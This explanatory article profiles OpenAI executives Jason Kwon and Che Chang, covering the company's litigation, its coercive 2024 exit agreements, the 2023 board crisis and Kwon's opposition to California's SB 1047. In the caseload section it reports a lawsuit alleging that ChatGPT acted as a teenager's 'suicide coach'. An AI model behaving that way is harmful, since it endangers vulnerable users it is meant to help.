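# Jason Kwon, Che Chang and OpenAI's legal and strategy leadership

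## Who Jason Kwon and Che Chang are and what they run

Jason Kwon is the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Che Chang is its general counsel, the chief in-house lawyer who runs the legal department and hires outside law firms. Kwon was general counsel until July 2023, when he became chief strategy officer and Chang succeeded him. Outside the company, both men are known mainly from disputes over safety review, safety laws, exit agreements that threatened departing employees' equity, and the subpoenas that OpenAI sent to nonprofit critics in 2025.

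Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits everyone. Large models soon cost more than donations could cover, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. A restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the cap and made the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. A committee of the Foundation's board governs safety and security practices at both organizations, as the Foundation explained when it appointed the AI safety researcher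 Paul Christiano. By August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users and two million business customers.

### Two careers and the 2023 handover

Kwon earned a bachelor's degree at Georgetown University, worked as a software engineer and product manager, and then earned a law degree at UC Berkeley, according to *Jason Kwon*, Stanford Law School's speaker biography for a 2026 event. He practised at the law firm Goodwin Procter, became assistant general counsel at the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, and served as general counsel of Y Combinator Continuity, an investment fund of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Legal Dive, a trade publication for in-house lawyers, also lists him as a former general counsel of ZeroDown, a real estate startup. Kwon became OpenAI's general counsel in 2021 and was its top lawyer when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

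Chang took a more specialised route. After a degree at UCLA and law school at Northwestern, he worked at Goodwin in roughly the same years as Kwon, as a technology transactions attorney whose clients included Reddit and Twilio. He then spent about six years at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, where he led the legal teams for its AI and machine learning business and its online marketplace. According to Stanford Law School's *Che Chang*, he also established Amazon's positions on AI policy and legislation and met regulators in several countries. Few lawyers had that background in 2021, when he joined OpenAI as its second lawyer. As deputy general counsel, he led the team that handled legal questions about the company's models, including ChatGPT.

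In July 2023, OpenAI promoted Chang to general counsel and hired Renny Hwang from Google to oversee litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Supercool': OpenAI’s New Top Lawyer Preps to Face Novel Issues* (2023). At Google, Hwang had managed the copyright fight with Oracle over the Java code in Android, which Google won at the US Supreme Court. Ben Rossen, a former lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, joined as senior counsel at about the same time. Both hires had experience relevant to OpenAI's legal problems. The FTC had opened an inquiry into OpenAI's data security practices and possible harm to consumers, and the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers had sued the company for copyright infringement.

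*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) identified Kwon as chief strategy officer on October 2, 2026. Chang was last firmly confirmed as general counsel in a Bloomberg Law podcast of December 2, 2025. No successor has been reported, which suggests that he still holds the post a year later.

### What Kwon oversees

The role of chief strategy officer varies between companies, and Kwon's version has grown. Gold House's *Jason Kwon* lists policy, legal and social impact research as his responsibilities. His Stanford Law School biography adds risk, human resources and international work. By September 2026, his speaker biography for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) had added marketing and communications and dropped human resources. The Gold House profile is undated, and placing it first is a guess based on its being the shortest of the three. All three include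 legal work, so the department Chang runs has remained under Kwon, its former head.

Turnover among OpenAI's executives probably caused several of these changes. In February 2026 the company named a chief people officer in OpenAI's *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* (2026), which may be why "people" dropped off Kwon's list. In April Fidji Simo, who ran most of the business side, went on medical leave, and an internal memo divided oversight of business and operations among Kwon, the chief financial officer Sarah Friar and the chief revenue officer Denise Dresser. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), the memo also moved the company's government efforts and "OpenAI for Countries", its programme of partnerships with national governments, into Kwon's strategy organisation. The Verge's *Openais agi boss is taking a leave of absence* (2026)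 reported that the head of marketing stepped down the same week and that her interim replacement, Gary Briggs, would report to Kwon.

Simo did not return to her full-time role. In August, Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken over many of her responsibilities, while some had gone to Kwon and others to Friar. Dresser was also leaving by then, so only Kwon and Friar remained of the three executives who had divided the business side in April.

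Communications appears to be the one area that has since moved away from Kwon. In 2024 the communications chief, Hannah Wong, reported directly to Altman, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024). Wong left in January 2026, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, ran the team in the interim. OpenAI considered placing the next communications chief under either Brockman or the chief marketing officer, according to Umoh's *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge* (September 2026). Placing the role under the chief marketing officer would probably have kept the work in Kwon's part of the company, since the interim marketing head had reported to him.

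On November 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, would become chief corporate affairs officer and report to Brockman from early December, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’: Jill Hazelbaker joins OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) lists the new post's responsibilities as communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media and partnerships. If the September biography was accurate, Kwon has lost communications and perhaps some brand work. OpenAI's description of Hazelbaker's job does not include product marketing, government work or legal affairs, so those presumably stay where they were.

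The boundary with Lehane is harder to draw. Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House and a former policy chief at Airbnb, became vice president of global policy in August 2024, with a seat on the executive team, according to Tanna (2024), *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, that Lehane "leads our policy team". His best-known campaign is for what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar AI rules and so create a national standard in practice, without waiting for Congress. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported three new hires for this state work in September.

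Yet every one of Kwon's biographies also lists policy first. Most likely, Lehane runs the policy team and its campaigns while Kwon oversees both policy and law at a higher level, though it is unclear whether Lehane reports to him. What the two men do in practice gives this reading some support. According to Lovely, Kwon gave employees a preview of a company blog post on AI policy on June 1, 2026. And when Lapowsky asked about the subpoenas to nonprofits, OpenAI answered that its legal team, not Lehane, was in charge of discovery (the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony), and pointed to Kwon's public defence of the subpoenas. So Kwon's side of the company handles demands for documents, even when the target is a political opponent, while Lehane is primarily responsible for lobbying campaigns.

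### How Chang runs the legal department

OpenAI had just over a hundred employees when Chang arrived. By late 2025 its legal team alone was almost that size, he said in a Bloomberg Law podcast interview, *OpenAI’s GC Chang Shares Insights from ‘Extremely Stressful’ Job* (2025). For the first year and a half he added commercial and product lawyers slowly, but that changed with ChatGPT. Its reception surprised him, he said in Turing Post's *OpenAI GC Che Chang on Managing Risks and Rewards of AI* (2023), and afterward he hired largely in response to whoever was asking questions or suing.

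Privacy regulators were the first to challenge OpenAI. In March 2023 the company had to take ChatGPT offline in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. Six copyright suits followed within about six months, from groups of authors and The New York Times, and OpenAI began looking for intellectual property lawyers. It also needed antitrust specialists because of scrutiny of its partnership with Microsoft, and more corporate lawyers because of attention to its unusual structure. In October 2024 the company announced that it had appointed Scott Schools, a former Justice Department official who had run ethics and compliance at Uber, as chief compliance officer (OpenAI, 2024). Chang says that the industry and the company change massively every three to six months and that he tries to recruit ahead of each change, but that "sometimes you just have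 to scramble after the fact".

Most recruits have been senior, because nobody has much time to train juniors. Some of the lawyers sit inside the product and research divisions. In another interview, *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), Chang said that technical staff listen to these lawyers because they are practical, and that "we'll put our foot down when we need to". He gave no example of a product the lawyers had stopped. The department also uses ChatGPT, for instance to take legal jargon out of texts meant for the public.

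Three outside firms lead OpenAI's defence in the copyright cases: Latham & Watkins, Morrison & Foerster, and Keker, Van Nest & Peters. Chang used to choose outside firms but now mostly leaves the choice to the heads of his teams. He said on the Bloomberg Law podcast that outside lawyers advise and often know more about their field, but OpenAI's own lawyers make the strategic choices and are "ultimately responsible for the outcomes".

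Chang is less involved in individual cases. His litigation email, hundreds or thousands of messages a day, goes to a separate folder that he skims every day or two. He reads what looks important and asks the team to explain some of its choices. He occasionally gives his view but otherwise defers to the specialists. He spends the rest of his week on financings, product launches, commercial deals, antitrust, policy and any current crisis. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Chang worked on nothing else for weeks. This is Chang's own account, and a general counsel has reasons to present himself as informed but not meddling. But it fits a department of about 90 lawyers with a separate head of litigation, and it is a reason not to assume that any particular motion or document request was Chang's personal decision.

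When Bloomberg Law asked Chang what kept him up at night, he said the overarching goal was to leave later generations a world "we don't feel bad about in hindsight", not to build the strongest model. Most of the interview, though, was about Sora 2, an app OpenAI had just released with a feed of AI-generated short videos. At launch, film studios and other copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters in these videos. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, replied that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. Three days after the launch, Altman announced a switch to opt-in.

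Several lawyers wondered why OpenAI, already defending so many infringement suits, had not started with opt-in. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suspected a play for media attention. Chang denied this, saying that if it had been a press stunt he "would not have done it this way", and described a deliberate process in which OpenAI consulted rights holders before and after the release. His denial is believable, since the episode gave opponents in court something to quote. His claim about consultation is harder to reconcile with a reversal after three days. Either the talks did not reveal how strongly the studios would object, or OpenAI heard the objection and launched anyway, and Chang did not say which. His defense of the process also does not show that he chose the opt-out design, and it is unclear who did.

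### The March 2026 ruling on chat logs

The copyright cases have also produced a judicial finding on OpenAI's conduct in discovery. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan handles discovery disputes in the suits by The New York Times, authors and others. One long-running dispute concerns logs, the stored records of users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that training on protected works is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The logs are relevant to that defence because they can show how often ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' works or substitutes for them.

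Wang had already ruled on a sample of 20 million logs. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright litigation. The two sides were to agree on how to remove details that could identify users, in line with her rulings on the first sample.

Wang's second finding was that Vinnie Monaco, who testified on OpenAI's behalf, "was not sufficiently or properly prepared". Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party seek testimony from a company rather than from one of its employees. The company must then choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person on topics listed in advance, so that it cannot avoid giving evidence by sending someone who knows nothing. Wang also found that the pattern of objections and the resulting answers "impeded, delayed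 and frustrated the fair examination" of OpenAI. Her wording follows another part of Rule 30, which allows a court to penalise anyone who obstructs a deposition in that way. She also ordered the production of Brockman's journal, which had come to light in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

The finding about Monaco reflects worse on OpenAI's lawyers than the order about the logs does. Large companies often lose arguments over how many documents to produce, and can do so in good faith. But lawyers are the ones who prepare a company witness and object during a deposition. By Chang's own standard, his department is responsible for both, whichever firm had lawyers in the room. That responsibility comes from his position, and nothing in the ruling as reported connects him personally with Monaco's preparation.

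### The caseload in December 2026

The copyright suits that began in 2023 are the oldest large part of the legal work, and they were still in discovery in March 2026. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with The Washington Post, Shutterstock and other content companies, but maintains that it needs no licence to train on copyrighted material.

More recently, state governments have begun suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

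The FTC is also investigating OpenAI again, three years after its first inquiry. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

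In more than a dozen private lawsuits, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's products caused harm. In the best known, the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, alleges that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach". OpenAI's lawyers responded that his misuse of the product caused his death. Lapowsky reported that they also requested mental health records for the extended family and any videos, eulogies or guest lists from his memorial service. The family's attorney, Jay Edelson, took the requests as a message that OpenAI would "make this litigation hell for you". OpenAI told Lapowsky that Lehane had no part in its legal strategy in the case, including the document requests, which leaves the legal department and its outside counsel responsible for those requests.

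## The exit agreements that threatened departing employees' equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Vox revealed the practice that month and published many of the documents. Kwon had signed one of them, and he was general counsel when Altman signed another.

### How the agreements worked

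OpenAI employees often receive most of their pay as equity, which they earn in stages on a vesting schedule set by their contract. They tend to regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. This equity consisted of units in a holding company. Under that company's incorporation documents, former employees who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units.

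In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. Many companies ask for one, usually in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI's release also contained a nondisparagement clause, which forbade the employee to criticise the company and had no end date. The agreement itself was secret. According to Vox's first report, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." In return for signing, the employee kept equity that had already vested, but could still lose it by later breaking the terms.

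The deadlines made it hard to get advice. In two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the equity terms allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative answered that the release required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing could affect their equity: "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book." Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

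Most departing employees signed the agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). His refusal left him free to discuss terms that those who had signed could not acknowledge.

OpenAI also applied pressure through tender offers, which are company-arranged sales in which holders of private-company equity can turn it into cash. After one former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company sent him documents, warning that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" if he did not sign. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part.

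This threat mattered even if OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Suppose an employee leaves in spring 2024 with vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender price. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that former employees could sell up to $2 million each in at least two past tender offers. If the employee signs, one such round could turn the whole holding into cash. If the employee refuses and OpenAI carries out the threat, the units keep their paper value but can't be sold. Even if OpenAI's valuation doubles and the units are worth $4 million on paper, the employee gets no cash until the company is listed or sold, neither of which was in prospect at the time, and bears the risk that the price falls first.

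The holding company's documents also let OpenAI buy out a former employee at any time for "fair market value". Employees told CNBC that they had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities whenever they received units, and they wondered whether OpenAI could use that figure to take the units for nothing. The units' value could change in the years after they were granted, so this fear may have been exaggerated. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

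### Who signed the documents and what they knew

Vox identified four signatories.

| Document | Relevant terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| General release | Lifetime nondisparagement and secrecy, in return for keeping vested equity | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
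| Incorporation documents of the holding company, April 10, 2023 | Loss of units without a release; company discretion over tender offers | Sam Altman, chief executive |

On May 18, a day after Vox's first report, Altman apologised on X for the provision on cancelling equity. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote. Kwon acknowledged in a message to employees, later leaked to Vox, that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that "The team did catch this ~month ago" and that "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me."

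Altman may not have known about the clauses. Chief executives sign long corporate documents on their lawyers' advice, and the 2023 documents may have carried forward a term from 2019. But he signed in three places, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge.

It is harder to believe that Kwon knew nothing of the condition. The separation letter to the departing employee states it plainly: "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". Kwon was also OpenAI's top lawyer when Altman signed the incorporation documents.

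Still, Kwon may have acted innocently. He joined in 2021, two years after the provision first appeared, and could have routinely signed a template he inherited. The letter mentions a release of claims, which sounds ordinary, and the lifetime ban on criticism was in a separate document that Lightcap signed. In the quoted remarks, Kwon also does not say that he had never seen the provision. A team can "catch" a clause by discovering it, or by realising that a familiar clause is indefensible. Kwon's signature makes it likely that he had at least seen the condition, but it does not show that he had thought about its effect on people.

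The change in the threat is harder to explain as an oversight. When a former employee's lawyer objected to the first agreement, someone at OpenAI had to consider the objection and approve different wording, so at least one person was paying attention to how the company used equity as leverage. Vox could not establish who authorised the new wording, and nothing published shows that Kwon or Altman took part in that exchange.

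OpenAI may have kept using the old terms after its legal team discovered the problem. Within days of Vox's first report, Kwon wrote that the team had caught it "~month" earlier, which would be roughly April 20. Lightcap signed a release with the old terms on April 29. Kwon's estimate is too loose to prove that the discovery came first, and redrafting contracts takes time. Even so, OpenAI could have immediately told departing employees to ignore the threat. It sent former employees a message to that effect on May 23, six days after Vox's first report.

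Chang was already general counsel in spring 2024, when OpenAI's representatives were insisting on seven-day deadlines. If the legal department maintained the company's standard paperwork, as legal departments usually do, he bears some responsibility for it. But no published account has turned up that says he drafted, signed or defended the agreements. In his message, Kwon took the blame for the whole period, including the months after he had handed over the post.

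### The release of former employees and its limits

On May 22, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreements. It also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kwon did not explain how the terms had come about, but said in a statement that the company was "sorry for the distress this has caused great people" and had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

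The exception for mutual clauses has a sensible purpose, because if OpenAI released only the employee, it would still have to keep its own promise of silence. But senior employees are probably the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, and their criticism would be especially informative. OpenAI has not said how many such agreements exist.

The May message also left the tender offers unresolved. Late that month, a former employee wrote to ask whether the company would exclude anyone from them, and under what circumstances. He had received no answer when CNBC reported on June 11. A spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of what they signed at departure. But the exit documents had made signing a condition of eligibility, so this assurance might not have covered people who refused to sign. Even at the same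 price, former employees were limited to $2 million in rounds where current employees could sell up to $10 million, and they usually sold months later.

People who had joined competitors were in a separate group and sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI said that the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and that past disclosures had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. This business concern is real but explains only the treatment of competitors' employees. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over the resale of their equity and that OpenAI was far from alone in "playing hardball". Control over tender offers was therefore less unusual than the threat to cancel vested equity, but using that control to obtain a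 signature made it coercive.

OpenAI changed the rules later in June. Current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and former employees working at competitors would no longer be excluded, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The company also promised not to enforce any provision that forced people to sell at fair market value. Current employees would still have priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. The new document did not mention "donation rounds", in which current employees could give equity to charity and receive tax benefits.

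The looser rules were in use by December. Fortune (2024) noted that the rules might even allow Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and held senior posts at Anthropic, to sell any OpenAI shares they owned.

### The SEC complaint and Kwon's letter to the senators

On July 1, 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, about a complaint already filed there. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to the Associated Press, which reported on it in Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter concerned OpenAI's employment agreements generally as well as its exit terms. It listed four violations, which the whistleblowers' law firm set out in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's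 *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- nondisparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- secrecy about agreements that themselves contained securities violations;
- a waiver of the money that Congress intended whistleblowers to receive.

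The legal basis was SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. The rule covers less than the employees were complaining about in May. It protects reports to the SEC but gives no general right to criticise an employer in public or to sell equity.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it notify past and current employees of their rights. They argued that a penalty was still needed despite OpenAI's reforms. They cited the SEC's 2015 sanction of the contractor KBR, which the agency imposed even though KBR agreed to fix its wording and contact the affected employees.

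In a July 22 letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as excluding them from tender offers.

Kwon wrote OpenAI's reply, dated July 31. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan name him as its author in the footnotes to their August 8 letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), and NDTV quoted the reply under his name. Kwon repeated that OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement agreements, except mutual ones. He added that the company had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 and that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. OpenAI had told employees about the changes in May, then written to them again and updated the relevant documents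 in July.

When the senators asked about tender offers, Kwon replied in his letter that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, which they had not asked about. It is odd that he didn't address tender offers, since he could have answered much of the question by citing the June policy. He may have been reluctant to give Congress a binding promise about future sales, but his reply left former employees with less certainty than he could easily have given them.

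Warren and Trahan also asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's signed agreement. A handbook that permits reports to the government is of limited use to an employee whose contract requires the company's consent to make them.

In a separate letter on August 1, Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements and for records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. His staff had requested documents in July, but OpenAI had not yet provided them, according to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had updated its documents and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency.

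No outcome of the SEC complaint has been reported. The agency has not necessarily rejected it, since it often closes inquiries without an announcement. The SEC still enforces the rule, but recent penalties have been smaller. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over agreements in which 148 former employees waived whistleblower awards, similar to the fourth violation alleged against OpenAI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Morrison Foerster is one of the firms defending OpenAI in the copyright cases. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, a thousand improper contracts would cost OpenAI $1 million, about half of what Kokotajlo alone had at stake.

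### Whistleblower law since 2024

California has since passed SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for a protected safety disclosure at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about rushed testing might have trouble showing that the risk was that great.

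Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, linked the bill to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

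Either version would give an OpenAI employee a much clearer right to take a safety concern to the government, but neither is aimed at the kind of deal Kokotajlo refused, in which a company lets people keep their vested equity only if they agree never to criticise it in public.

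## Kwon on safety review inside OpenAI and on AI safety laws

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman resigned the same day. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Kwon, who had been chief strategy officer for about four months, sided with the executives who wanted Altman back, although one of the complaints against Altman was that he had misreported Kwon's advice.

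### What Kwon told the staff and the board

On Saturday night Kwon told employees in a memo that OpenAI was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return (Fortune, 2023). The board had not agreed to their return. By Sunday Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and now interim chief executive, was pressing the directors to reinstate Altman, and she and several other executives wanted them to resign.

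The evidence for what Kwon told the directors is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reported that he accused the board of violating its fiduciary duties, the legal duties directors owe to the organisation they govern, and said it could not be the board's duty to let the company die. Sutskever later described such a meeting under oath, in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He recalled executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replying that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever did not say which executives made the argument.

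Toner also said that an OpenAI lawyer warned her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duty if she did not resign immediately, Fortune (2023) reported in December. She did not name the lawyer. The warning resembles what Kwon reportedly said at the meeting, but that is not enough to attribute it to him or to Chang.

Delaware courts largely hold nonprofit directors to the same standards as directors of ordinary companies, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained after the crisis. But OpenAI had told investors and employees that its company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the mission set out in its charter. The directors therefore had to care about the company's survival mainly as a means to that mission. Kwon still had a serious argument, because nearly all employees were threatening to quit and Microsoft was offering them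 jobs. If they had left, the nonprofit might have kept control of a company with few employees while the same people built the same models elsewhere.

That is a reason for the board to reconsider, but it does not show that the directors broke the law. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for a new board, found that the directors had "broad discretion" to fire Altman, though his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Fortune (2024). Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert at the 2026 trial, said a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

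### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed safety review

The complaint about Kwon's advice concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on November 6, 2023. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft deployment safety board reviewed models before release. The question is whether Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip this review when they had not.

In a video deposition that jurors in Musk's suit saw in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had falsely cited the legal department, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). She said that when she checked with Kwon, his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model in her testimony as GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's suit accuses OpenAI's leaders of turning to moneymaking behind his back, according to Fortune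 (2026).

According to Windows Central, which was relaying The Wall Street Journal, a screenshot reportedly from Murati's Slack account showed Altman indicating that the legal team did not think the model needed review. OpenAI's lead lawyer contradicted him. If the screenshot is genuine, Altman did attribute this view to the lawyers, but it remains unclear whether any of them held it.

Two former directors also gave evidence against Altman, but both accounts have weaknesses. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the DSB is the safety board). He testified that the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about it. He also did not know whether the model had gone through review, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". According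 to Sarkari Forms, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department, but she connected this to a launch in India. Other accounts treat that launch as a separate episode involving the original GPT-4, so she may have combined the two.

More likely than not, Altman misreported the legal department's position. Murati's testimony is direct evidence of what he and Kwon told her. Altman could still have an innocent explanation, because Chang, not Kwon, was running the legal department by the time OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. If the exchange took place that autumn, another lawyer might have told Altman that no review was necessary, and Kwon might have disagreed or not known. None of these accounts identifies such a lawyer, though.

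Kwon's answer, as Murati relayed it, differed from Altman's, but that does not show that he defended safety review. He could have said that review was required, or only that the lawyers had not decided. Murati also appears to have said that the review did take place. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Schizer to assume that the model had escaped review, but that assumption is not evidence.

The directors still had reasons to take the complaint seriously. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The complaint also mattered because a safety board cannot do its job if executives can avoid it by citing legal advice that nobody gave.

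WilmerHale nevertheless found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Toner told The Wall Street Journal much the same, attributing the dismissal to a lack of trust, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, also rejected the idea that the dispute was about AI safety. These views are compatible with Murati's testimony, because even if GPT-4 Turbo was safe to release, the directors could object that they couldn't rely on what Altman told colleagues about its review.

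### Kwon's letter against SB 1047

Kwon's best-known position on safety law is his opposition to California's SB 1047, which he stated in a signed letter on August 21, 2024, to Scott Wiener, the state senator who had introduced the bill. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The plan would have had to address "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

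Kwon's main premise was that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, because a patchwork of state laws would leave developers unsure what they had to do. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better, but Congress had not passed one and he doubted that it would. He pointed out that California had faced the same choice over data privacy and had passed its own law. Kwon's premise is a good reason to prefer a federal law to a state one, but the legislature was choosing between a state law and no law, and the premise is a much weaker reason to prefer no law.

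He also argued that AI matters so much to national security and to competition with other countries that the federal government should set the rules. It does have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that California lacks. Wiener replied that the bill would help national security, and cited support from two former defence officials, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid is useful to the country, whichever government requires the test. To turn national security and competition into arguments against the bill, Kwon needed to show that a particular duty would expose secrets or slow American companies enough to matter.

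Kwon's third premise was that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. This is a strong reply to the prediction that companies would move to escape the law, but it is less effective against the broader worry that compliance costs and legal risk would discourage people from building large models at all. Anthropic, which is also in San Francisco and would have faced the same duties as OpenAI, had asked for amendments and received many of them. It told Newsom the same week that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

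Wiener also complained that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill. This was perhaps his best point, since Kwon's three premises, even if true, did not show which of the bill's requirements OpenAI thought unworkable.

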